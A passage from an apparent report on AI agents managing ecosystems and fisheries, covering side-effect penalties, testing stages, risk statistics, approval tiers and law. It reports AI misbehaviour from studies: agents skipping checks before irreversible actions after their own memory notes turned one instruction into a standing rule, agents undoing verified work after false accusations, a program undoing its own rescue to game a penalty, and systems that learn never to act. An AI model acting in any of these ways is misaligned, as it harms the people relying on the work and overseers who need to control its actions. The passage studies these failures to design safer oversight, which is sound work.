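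Researchers have since tried a similar penalty on language-model agents. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes agents whose favours for one software team sometimes damage the work of an absent team. Penalising that damage cut the share of risky favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the added safety came from helping less. An automatic check that reported later errors seemed to let agents keep helping while choosing safer methods.

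None of these experiments involved an ecosystem, and using the penalties to manage one is still a proposal.

### When doing nothing also causes permanent loss

Now suppose a disease reaches the pond and will kill every frog. The program can move some of them to clean tanks, which would subtract 1 point but raise the frog score from 0 to 8. Attainable utility preservation penalises any change from what would have happened otherwise, including an improvement. With $\lambda = 2$, the rescue scores about −6.3 and letting the frogs die scores 0.

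Penalizing only harmful changes solves part of the problem. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes such a penalty. With it, the program loses only 1 point for rescuing the frogs, but it still loses nothing for letting them die. Unless it is rewarded for saving them, it will leave them in the pond.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) accept that doing nothing can end badly, but they don't count the result as a side effect because the agent didn't cause it. This definition is reasonable for a robot carrying a box across a room but unsuitable for a conservation agency, whose job is to prevent losses it didn't cause.

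The result depends on the baseline, which is the situation the penalty compares the program's results against. The table gives total scores when the penalty counts only losses, assuming the managers would have carried out the same rescue without the program.

| Baseline | Leave the frogs | Rescue the frogs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing at this step | 0 | −1 | Ignores losses already under way |
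| Having done nothing since the start | 0 | −1 | Can reward undoing a success |
| The pond before the disease | −6.7 | −2.3 | Resists natural and welcome change |
| What the managers would have done | −5.3 | −1 | Repeats the managers' mistakes |
| An agreed minimum frog score of 5 | −3.3 | −1 | Covers only what people think to list |

The step-by-step baseline also handles slow harm poorly. Suppose the program opens a sluice for the farm, and the pond will dry out in three years unless someone closes it. If the penalty covers effects up to three years ahead, it applies when the sluice opens. From then on, the pond will dry out if the program does nothing, so leaving the sluice open adds no further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues show this flaw in a simulated house, where an agent leaves a door open and the wind knocks over a vase. They recommend comparing outcomes with what would have happened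 if the agent had done nothing from the start.

But that baseline can make a program undo its own work. In the 2018 tests, a program earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. Under several versions of the penalty, the program collected the reward and then put the vase back, because without its help the vase would have broken. A program with a one-off reward for rescuing frogs could return them to the infected pond. Some undoing is useful, such as closing the sluice. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest that it may be worth encouraging undoing over short periods, but that reversing old changes could hurt people who have come to rely on them.

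The pond's original state is an appealing baseline for conservation because the program is then penalized for neglect, but it can also lead the program to block normal changes. In another 2018 test, a program with this baseline took sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. A program managing a pond might similarly try to stop a normal summer drop in the water level or keep a heron away.

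Using the managers' usual practice as the baseline for the penalty avoids treating inaction as safe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy to compare an agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. But a baseline drawn from American foresters' practice in the 1940s would have treated putting out every fire as normal.

For a declining ecosystem, the agency should put the losses it most wants to prevent directly into the objective, whatever their cause, for example by limiting the chance of extinction. A side-effect penalty can then cover damage that nobody thought to list. Lindner and colleagues also suggest treating a large penalty as a reason to ask a person rather than to stop. That would work for the frogs if someone can answer in time to save them.

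### Training on several futures and matched cases

Training one program in many simulators can teach it to be cautious about thresholds, but it can also teach it never to act. Suppose an action gains 10 points in an ordinary simulator and loses 100 in one with a tipping point. The action gains points on average only if fewer than one simulator in eleven has a tipping point. A programmer who adds tipping points to a fifth of the simulators as a precaution will train the program to avoid the action altogether, unless the surveys contain some sign of which simulator it is in.

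The training set should therefore also include futures in which waiting leads to collapse, and information that helps tell the futures apart. Researchers have tried parts of this with the forest simulator BoreaRL and the marine-reserve planner CAPTAIN, but training one policy across fisheries with different tipping points was only a proposal in 2023.

Matched cases more directly train a model to balance acting and waiting. Suppose two files describe the same diseased pond and a laboratory test that will take six weeks. In the first file, the frog population is stable, so the manager should wait for the result. In the second, half the frogs die every week, so the manager should move some now. The model earns a reward only if it gets both cases right, as in the AgentAbstain test.

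SMB Bench, a grocery test by Bansal and colleagues, offers a useful standard for choosing such cases. It kept 18 of the 42 candidate tasks screened. In each, the business looked the same on the first day whether or not trouble was coming, ignoring the trouble did measurable damage in most of the stores, and a workable remedy existed. The wording of environmental cases should also vary. If every case that calls for waiting contains the word "irreversible", the model may learn to stop whenever it sees that word, and it would then hesitate to rescue a species when the case describes extinction as irreversible.

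The training examples need to include good decisions to wait, as well as mistaken actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes small models trained on examples of mistakes. None of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when a request could have referred to more than one. The paper cites earlier work that taught models to ask by showing them conversations with good clarifying questions.

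In the closest environmental trial, Northen and Wang gave Qwen3-30B extra training that reduced harmful choices without stopping the model from acting when it should. But the trial's scenarios ended with a written choice, and nobody has shown that training on matched cases improves decisions about a real ecosystem over many years.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish guidance on how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be exceptionally helpful while avoiding unsafe actions. It asks for special caution before destructive actions, because that is when a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Because waiting for an answer can waste time, it suggests that Claude make its choices reversible and keep working in the meantime.

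OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. It also lists controlling side effects and expressing uncertainty as ways to limit the damage from mistakes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. According to a summary by the website shtefai, the Spec usually describes behaviour zero to three months ahead of OpenAI's current models, so it is partly a target.

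This guidance recommends both caution and progress, but it is general. An agency would still have to tell a model how fast the frogs are dying and who can approve a rescue at the weekend.

Some evidence suggests that models follow the guidance when the danger is visible. The newest Claude and GPT models never cancelled a booking when the search results showed two possible matches. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took an irreversible action without a necessary check in fewer than 1% of simulated high-stakes tasks.

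That caution depended on the notes the models had saved from earlier sessions. The researchers had each model do a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated file, and told it not to keep asking for confirmation. The model then wrote a note for later sessions. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped the check in 66–81% of high-stakes tasks and Opus 4.7 in 35–58%, depending on the kind of task. Most of the notes had turned a remark about one chore into a standing rule. An environmental agency could cause the same problem by telling an AI agent to stop asking about sensor files and later letting it operate a sluice.

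Claude Sonnet 5 was less careful even without notes. When carrying out a batch of already reviewed decisions, one of which was harmful, it acted without the check 33% of the time without notes and 63% of the time with its own notes. Managers often approve work in batches, so this case may matter more to them than a single dramatic decision.

False accusations can also lead agents to destroy good work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 by wrongly blaming them for errors. The rate of harmful "corrections" across the two models was about 42%. Adding a written rule that the agent must find new evidence before undoing verified work reduced the rate to 13%. Software that blocked destructive steps until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed again reduced it to 12%.

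These experiments didn't compare models trained with and without the published guidance, so they can't show how much of the caution comes from it. The last experiment suggests that a specific instruction for the task can add a lot of caution. For the pond, the instruction could forbid the agent to return frogs to the water without a new disease test, but allow it to move them out at once if the deaths continue.

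## Testing the system and putting it to work

A written rule about frogs or quotas helps only if the system follows it, so an agency should check that it does before using the system on the last pond or the only cod stock. The agency can work through five stages, starting where mistakes do no harm.

| Stage | What the agency can learn | What it still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials | How the system copes with collapses, delays and missing surveys | Whether the real ecosystem works like the simulator |
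| Replay of past cases | What the system would have advised at the time | What would have happened if managers had followed the advice |
| Silent running beside human managers | Whether the system copes with live data, and where it disagrees with the managers | Whose choices are better |
| Small, reversible field trial | Effects that show quickly | Slow effects, and effects that appear only at large scale |
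| Wider use, in steps | Slow effects, if someone keeps measuring | Whether the next model will behave the same way |

If the system fails at any stage, its developers should fix it and go back to the simulator, because the repaired version has no test record.

### Trying out a rule on simulated fish

Fisheries scientists have a well-developed method for the first stage. They needed one because large experiments on fish populations are almost impossible, as De Oliveira, Kell and colleagues point out in *Managing without best predictions*. Their method, management strategy evaluation, tests a whole routine in simulation, including the surveys, the analysis and the rule that sets the catch. Punt, Butterworth and colleagues (2014), in *Management strategy evaluation*, describe seven steps:

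1. Managers and the people affected turn their aims into measurable scores.
2. Scientists list what they are unsure about.
3. They build several "operating models", simulators that each represent one way the real fishery might work.
4. They fit these models to real data.
5. Managers choose the rules to test.
6. Analysts run every rule in every model.
7. Managers compare the results and choose between the trade-offs.

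In the sixth step, the operating model produces a survey with realistic errors. The rule sets a catch from that survey alone, simulated boats take the fish, and the next year begins. Every rule is tested against the same random events. Each run should cover at least one or two generations of the animal, which meant 100 years for bowhead whales.

This method can only compare rules that someone has proposed, as Montealegre-Mora and colleagues note. Reinforcement learning can generate new rules, which evaluators can then test in simulators that the developers did not use for training.

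The test should use the actual system, not a simplified stand-in. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea found that only four of the 18 evaluations it reviewed had simulated the real stock assessment. An earlier comparison had shown that replacing the full assessment with a shortcut could change which rule performed best. For a language-model agent, the real system includes its prompt, tools and saved notes, because notes about a minor chore can lead an agent to skip important checks.

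Hidden tipping points need special treatment in testing. When the International Whaling Commission tests catch rules, its scientists rank each simulated possibility as high, medium or low in plausibility and ignore the low ones. Punt and colleagues write that there is seldom evidence for thresholds in fish stocks, so a tipping point could be left out of the tests because no stock has come close enough to reveal it. Their guidelines suggest a safer approach, which is to include every potential source of uncertainty unless there is clear evidence that it doesn't apply. Testers should set the threshold at different levels in different simulators, leave it out of some, and keep these settings hidden from the developers.

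### Scoring needless delay

A test that counts only the damage a system causes will favour a system that does nothing. In a hypothetical test, 1,000 simulated ponds contain sick frogs. In half of them, moving the frogs would carry the disease to a healthy population and wipe out that population. In the other half, the frogs die out unless someone moves them. A system that always advised against moving the frogs would be charged with no damage, even though the frogs in 500 ponds would die out.

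| System | Populations lost by moving frogs | Populations lost by waiting | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves frogs | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Always moves frogs | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Tests for the disease, then decides | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Testers should report both kinds of loss, much as AgentAbstain gives credit only to agents that handle both versions of a task. They should also work out the best score possible with the same information. If no test could distinguish the two kinds of pond, every system would lose about 500 populations, so a score of 500 would not be evidence of a flaw in the system.

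Fisheries managers already combine safety with other aims. For tropical tunas, the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) wants less than a 15% chance that any stock falls below its limit, as much catch as possible, and catch limits that change by no more than 25% from one period to the next, according to ICCAT's *multiTT MSE*. A cap on changes can cause needless delay. At 25% per period, cutting a catch by 70% takes five periods, so the trials should include a stock that collapses quickly.

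### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a quota system makes 300 independent decisions in a simulator and none causes a permanent loss. If the true risk per decision is $p$, the chance of seeing no losses is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so testers can be 95% confident that the risk is no higher than about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the same limit, and doctors use this shortcut for complications they have not yet seen, as Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

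A 1% risk sounds small, but a manager who sets a quota every year for 50 years takes it 50 times. The chance of at least one permanent loss is then

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%.$$

To keep that chance below 5%, the risk per decision has to be about 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 clean decisions to show.

| Clean decisions in testing | Upper limit on the risk per decision | Chance of a loss in 50 decisions at that limit |
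|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

This calculation assumes that each decision carries a separate risk, but slow damage builds up because each high quota leaves fewer fish to survive the next one. Simulating the whole 50 years as one run is better because it captures this buildup. If 59 such runs show no failures, testers can directly put the 50-year risk at 5% or less. That takes 2,950 simulated decisions, about as many as before. Each run should also continue after the last decision until any delayed effects have had time to appear.

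*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can matter whether progress carries over between attempts. It considers an AI agent that could do harm only by completing four steps in order, and that failed all ten tests of each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, testers can use these results to bound its chance of completing the task below 1% over 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results support that bound for only 10 attempts. Ecological damage often carries over too, so a lake that has lost half its plants starts the next year closer to turning green.

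The 39% is an upper limit, and managers shouldn't treat it as a forecast. If every level of risk seemed equally likely before testing, then after 300 decisions without a loss, the average chance of a loss in the next 50 would be about 14%. If leaving a species alone carried a 20% chance of extinction, a manager who compared that with 39% would reject what is probably the safer option. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire in this way, and concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative". Combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*.

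If one loss occurs, testers need about 4,750 decisions instead of 3,000 to support the same 0.1% limit. They also have to fix the number in advance, or they could keep testing until the record happened to look good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require a fixed number of runs for a related problem, estimating the chance that the next run shows a kind of failure nobody has seen before. A classic estimate divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of runs, so five such types in 1,000 runs suggest a 0.5% chance of a new one. Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often testers check it, so they can stop as soon as it is low enough. They tried the method on records of coding agents, and nobody has yet applied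 it to an ecosystem.

The average loss rate in testing also depends on the mix of test conditions. Suppose a system causes a loss in 2% of simulated drought years and 0.1% of ordinary years. If half the test years are droughts, the average is about 1%. If droughts really occur one year in ten, weighting the results to match gives an expected loss rate of 0.29%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes this kind of reweighting. It lets testers simulate many more droughts than would occur naturally, which is sensible because droughts account for most of the losses.

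None of these numbers includes the chance that the simulator is wrong. If testers spread 3,000 decisions over 30 different simulators, they have tried only 30 versions of how the world might work. Even if all 30 are clean and are a fair sample of the possibilities, as many as 10% of the possible worlds could still hold a disaster. Punt and colleagues advise managers not to require a risk as low as 0.1% a year, because simulations determine such small probabilities very poorly. They think the method's strength is comparing rules. Three thousand clean runs are a good reason to move a system to the next stage, but they don't show that the risk to a real fishery is as low as 0.1%.

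### Replaying cases without giving away the ending

In a replay test, testers give the system the records that managers had when they made a past decision and ask what it would have done. A language model's training data probably includes accounts of the most famous cases. If testers ask what quota it would have set for northern cod in 1989, a low answer may show only that the training data covered the collapse.

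Telling the model to ignore what happened later doesn't solve this. In 2025 Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu found that language models could recall economic figures from their training period even when told to respect a cut-off date. When names were hidden, the models could often still work out the company and the date from small clues. A file about a cold-water fish, a capelin collapse and a moratorium would be just as easy to recognise.

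Testers can disguise a case more thoroughly by changing the species and place, shifting the dates, and multiplying every weight by the same arbitrary number, which leaves the stock's percentage changes intact. They should then ask the model to name the original case and discard the test if it can. A wrong guess doesn't prove that the model's answers are unaffected by having seen the case in training, so testers should also write a second version in which the same opening leads to recovery, with evidence in the file that would let a careful reader tell the two apart. A model that relies on memory will give the same advice for both versions. The safest cases are unpublished agency files and decisions made after the model's training ended, although few recent decisions about slow systems have an outcome yet.

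Any system, even one with no language model, can also benefit from hindsight if it is tested on revised data. Scientists revise their estimates of past fish stocks, so today's figures for cod in the 1980s already include the correction that managers needed but did not have. Testers have to use the estimates that were available at the time.

If every test case is a famous disaster caused by an intervention, a system that always advises stopping will get a perfect score. The test set should also include rescues that came too late, like that of the Christmas Island pipistrelle, and ordinary years in which managers carried on and nothing went wrong.

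Replay shows what the system would have advised, but not what the advice would have achieved. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate the second from records of decisions that other people made. It gives more weight to records that resemble what the new policy would do. If past managers chose action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ with probability $b(a_t|s_t)$, and the new policy would choose it with probability $\pi(a_t|s_t)$, the record's weight is

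$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{b(a_t|s_t)}.$$

Suppose the new policy closes a lake to fishing whenever its stock is low, and past managers did this in only one of every ten low years. Each low year in which a lake was closed multiplies the weight of that lake's record by 10, so a lake closed through three low years gets a weight of 1,000. The result can then depend almost entirely on one lake that did well by chance. If managers never closed a lake when its stock was low, the records contain no examples of the new policy's closures to reweight.

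Off-policy evaluation also gives wrong results if managers acted on information that nobody recorded. If they cut quotas after fishers complained of poor catches, and the complaints are missing from the database, low quotas will seem to cause the declines that follow them. A record that ends after ten years also can't show harm that takes 20 years to appear. The method works best for frequent decisions with quick results, such as where to send starfish divers next week.

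### From silent running to wider use

In silent running, the system makes real recommendations that the managers don't see until they have made their own decision. This shows whether the system can handle late surveys, missing values and changed file formats. Silent running also produces forecasts that scientists can score when the next survey arrives.

A silent trial on a single yearly quota is a weak test of the system. If one recommendation in ten is badly wrong, a three-year trial has a 73% chance of revealing no bad recommendations. A trial on about 30 separate lakes, like those in Alberta's walleye programme, would have about a 96% chance of revealing at least one in a single season, if the errors are independent.

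A field trial should meet the timing test for learning by acting, so that managers can notice and reverse harm before it becomes permanent. It needs comparison sites, a limit on how much the system can change, and written conditions for stopping. An agency with 30 lakes can start with one or two. For northern cod, the agency could only keep the system's quota close to the one managers would have chosen, and the surveys are too imprecise to detect the effect of such a small difference. A cod trial would therefore test the working routine but not show whether the system's quotas were better.

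An agency has to expand its use of the system no faster than results come in. Suppose effects take five years to show, and an agency with 30 lakes starts with one and doubles the number every year. It will be using the system on all 30 by the time the first lake produces a result. If the agency wants to learn from each step, it has to wait five years between steps.

ICCAT adopted an interim catch rule for North Atlantic albacore in 2017 and a full procedure, with conditions for setting the rule aside, in 2021, according to its *NALB MSE*. Those conditions have not applied since. But the simulation code was not reviewed until 2018, a year after ICCAT adopted the interim rule. A coding error could have affected real catches by then, so an agency should have the code checked before it adopts a rule.

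### Who decides, and who can stop it

Johnson and Pine argue that people affected by a decision should shape its objectives and suggest options, while officials with legal authority make the choice and answer for it. Scientists should predict what each option would do without recommending one, because any recommendation reflects their values. An AI system that recommends a single quota creates the same problem. It should present several options with their likely results, unless officials have already agreed on how to weigh those results.

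Johnson and Pine also want a decision analyst with no policy agenda to keep the process tied to the agreed objectives. They warn that researchers who take on this job informally can produce advocacy that looks like analysis. The company that sells the system has an even stronger interest in the outcome, so it shouldn't supply the analyst.

In *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy*, Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022) point out that people choose not only a program's objectives but also which facts count as the state and which actions are possible. A program that can only set quotas will never propose closing a spawning ground. A technology company that builds the program could therefore shape the decision even though officials have the final say. Chapman and colleagues accept that older models raise some of the same problems, but think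 reinforcement learning makes them worse because its solutions are harder to question. They are warning about a technique that was still mostly a proposal, and they document no case of such harm. They recommend consulting the communities that depend on the resource, keeping the data and software open, and settling in advance who is legally responsible.

Responsibility for a collapse could be hard to establish. Chapman and colleagues note that a negligence claim requires foreseeable harm, and a developer could say that nobody could have foreseen what a self-trained program would do. Good test records weaken that defence, because if the simulated trials showed the system crossing a threshold, the developer and the agency both knew it could happen.

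Tuna managers have a working example of divided roles. Under the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission's *Conservation and Management Measure on a Management Procedure* (2025), a scientific contractor runs the rule for South Pacific albacore, a scientific committee reviews the result, and the member governments apply it.

Fishery managers who use a simulation-tested rule to set catch limits also agree on what counts as "exceptional circumstances", usually evidence outside the range the simulations covered. For southern bluefin tuna, scientists look for such evidence every year. If it is serious enough, they recommend a different catch limit from the rule's, as Valero, Maunder and Aires-da-Silva (2025) show in *Exceptional Circumstances*. An AI system needs the same kind of check, and someone other than its developer should run it.

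The clause can fail when people disagree about whether it applies. In April 2025, scientists reviewed a new genetic estimate of the western Atlantic bluefin tuna stock but did not decide whether it counted as an exceptional circumstance, according to ICCAT's meeting report (2025). ICCAT's scientific committee could not agree later that year either, so the tested rule still applied and gave a catch limit of 2,568 tonnes. Under the protocol, catches up to 120% of that figure would not count as exceptional. The commission's new management plan (ICCAT, 2025) set the limit at exactly 120%, or 3,081.6 tonnes, for each year from 2026 to 2028. Testers should therefore simulate the system on the assumption that managers will use any safety margin in full. The clause should also state what happens if the scientists can't agree.

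Stopping the software isn't always safe. If an agent that controls a dam shuts down, the gates still need to be in a safe position. Ending a frog rescue halfway may kill the frogs, and suddenly stopping a large aerosol programme would cause rapid warming, known as termination shock. The agency should write a fallback plan for each intervention, test it in the simulator, and name a person who can trigger it without first proving that the system caused harm.

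### Which actions need approval

If people must approve everything, they will soon stop reading what they approve. The agency can save their attention for actions that are slow to show results or hard to undo:

| Action | Approval |
|---|---|
| Reading data or running simulations | None |
| A change within tested limits that shows its effects quickly and can be reversed | None for each act, but a log and a cap on the total change |
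| A change outside those limits, or one with slow effects | A named manager |
| An irreversible step | The official with legal responsibility, after an independent review |
| An emergency rescue | Given in advance, up to a stated number of animals |

The cap on the total matters because small steps add up. An agent allowed to raise a water release by 2% a week without asking could nearly triple it in a year.

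Before asking for approval, an agent can look for reasons why the action might be wrong. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on everyday computer tasks. Before each action that would change something, the agent states what it expects, lists specific ways it could be mistaken, and checks them with steps that change nothing. On the harder tasks, its success rate was 84.7%, compared with 63.5% for a method that looked for evidence in favour of the action. The agent goes ahead if it can neither confirm nor dismiss a suspicion. That is reasonable for booking a restaurant, but an agent about to release a species should send the open question to a person.

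Human approval is also weaker protection than it sounds. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. People also miss events that a system doesn't flag. In a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students with a computer aid missed 41% of the events it didn't flag, while students without one missed 3% of the same events.

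A committee that spends days on a quota may do better than someone reading one image after another, but it can't quickly discover its mistakes. Managers can write down their own judgement before seeing the system's advice, as they did during silent running. The agency can also slip a few deliberately flawed recommendations into the review, count how many the reviewers catch, and withdraw the rest before anyone acts on them. If reviewers catch only half, the agency shouldn't treat their approval as a strong safeguard.

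### What the law requires

Environmental law mostly regulates the decision, regardless of what software helped to make it. The U.S. National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major actions that could significantly affect the environment. The study must cover irreversible commitments of federal resources and, since a 2023 amendment, the environmental harm from not acting. But the act doesn't forbid a harmful choice. In April 2025 the president directed agencies in a memorandum to make maximum use of technology in environmental reviews for infrastructure. The next month, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the content of the studies the act requires. Judges are therefore less likely to correct a poor AI-drafted study, and the agency has to find the errors itself.

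Rules about government AI protect the environment unevenly. White House guidance from 2024 required extra safeguards for federal AI systems that could cause irreversible or significant environmental damage. The guidance that replaced it in April 2025 dropped the environment from its general definition of systems that need such safeguards, though it still covers safety-critical functions of dams. The European Union's AI Act counts safety components in water supply as high-risk, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't include fishing quotas or conservation. The Act requires human oversight of the systems it lists and mentions the tendency to over-rely on automated output.

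Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closest to what slow, irreversible interventions need. It sorts systems into four levels, based partly on how they affect an ecosystem's sustainability and whether that effect can be reversed. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. But the government wrote the directive for administrative decisions such as permits and benefits, so it may not cover software that advises a minister on a cod quota. An agency outside its scope could still adopt the same levels.

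### Keeping watch for decades

A forest or fishery programme may last 50 years, and the language model behind it may be out of date within a year. Monitoring money is also easy to cut, because the harm appears later. In 2024 the commission for southern bluefin tuna reduced funding for a programme that estimates the number of young fish by genetic tagging. Preece, Davies and Hillary (2025) concluded in *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances* that the tested catch rule could no longer run as designed. If the cuts continue, scientists will have to write and test a new rule.

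The same review found a second problem with the catch rate of Japanese longline boats, the main reason the rule recommended a higher catch for 2027–29. The boats now fish a shrinking area, and the statistical model predicts high catch rates in places where nobody fished. A similar problem had made northern cod look healthier than it was, although the tuna scientists also have genetic evidence that their stock is recovering. They left the catch limit unchanged and asked for a further review of the data.

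An agency can protect monitoring by paying for it at the start. A survey that costs $200,000 a year for 50 years needs a fund of about $6.3 million, if the fund earns 2% a year above inflation. The agency can also write the survey into the rule that governs the intervention. Under the International Whaling Commission's procedure for commercial whaling, catch limits fall to zero if new survey estimates don't arrive in time, so whalers have a reason to want the survey done. That works when stopping is the safe choice. In a captive-breeding programme, where it isn't, a missed survey should trigger an emergency count while the animals' care continues.

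Each new model needs the full set of simulated trials and a period of silent running beside the old one, even if its developer describes the change as minor, because earlier clean runs are evidence only about the version that produced them. The agency can avoid some of this work if the language model only gathers evidence and drafts options, while a short, explicit rule sets the quota. The agency can store that rule, and its staff can still read and run it in 30 years, whereas a company may withdraw a hosted model at any time.

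Even when a rule stays fixed, the signals it uses can become unreliable. From 1998 to 2012, managers set Pacific sardine catches partly based on the sea temperature at a pier in California. By 2013, scientists had found that temperatures at the pier no longer followed the same trend as most offshore measurements, and the managers later revised the rule. An agency should schedule a full review every few years, even when the yearly checks find nothing wrong.

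When AI is involved, the decision record that Johnson and Pine recommend also needs to include the model's version, its instructions, the data it received, the options it offered and the name of the person who approved the choice. Each prediction also needs a due date and an office responsible for checking it. If a system predicts in 2026 how many adult cod there will be in 2036, someone who may not yet work for the department will have to find that prediction and compare it with the survey.
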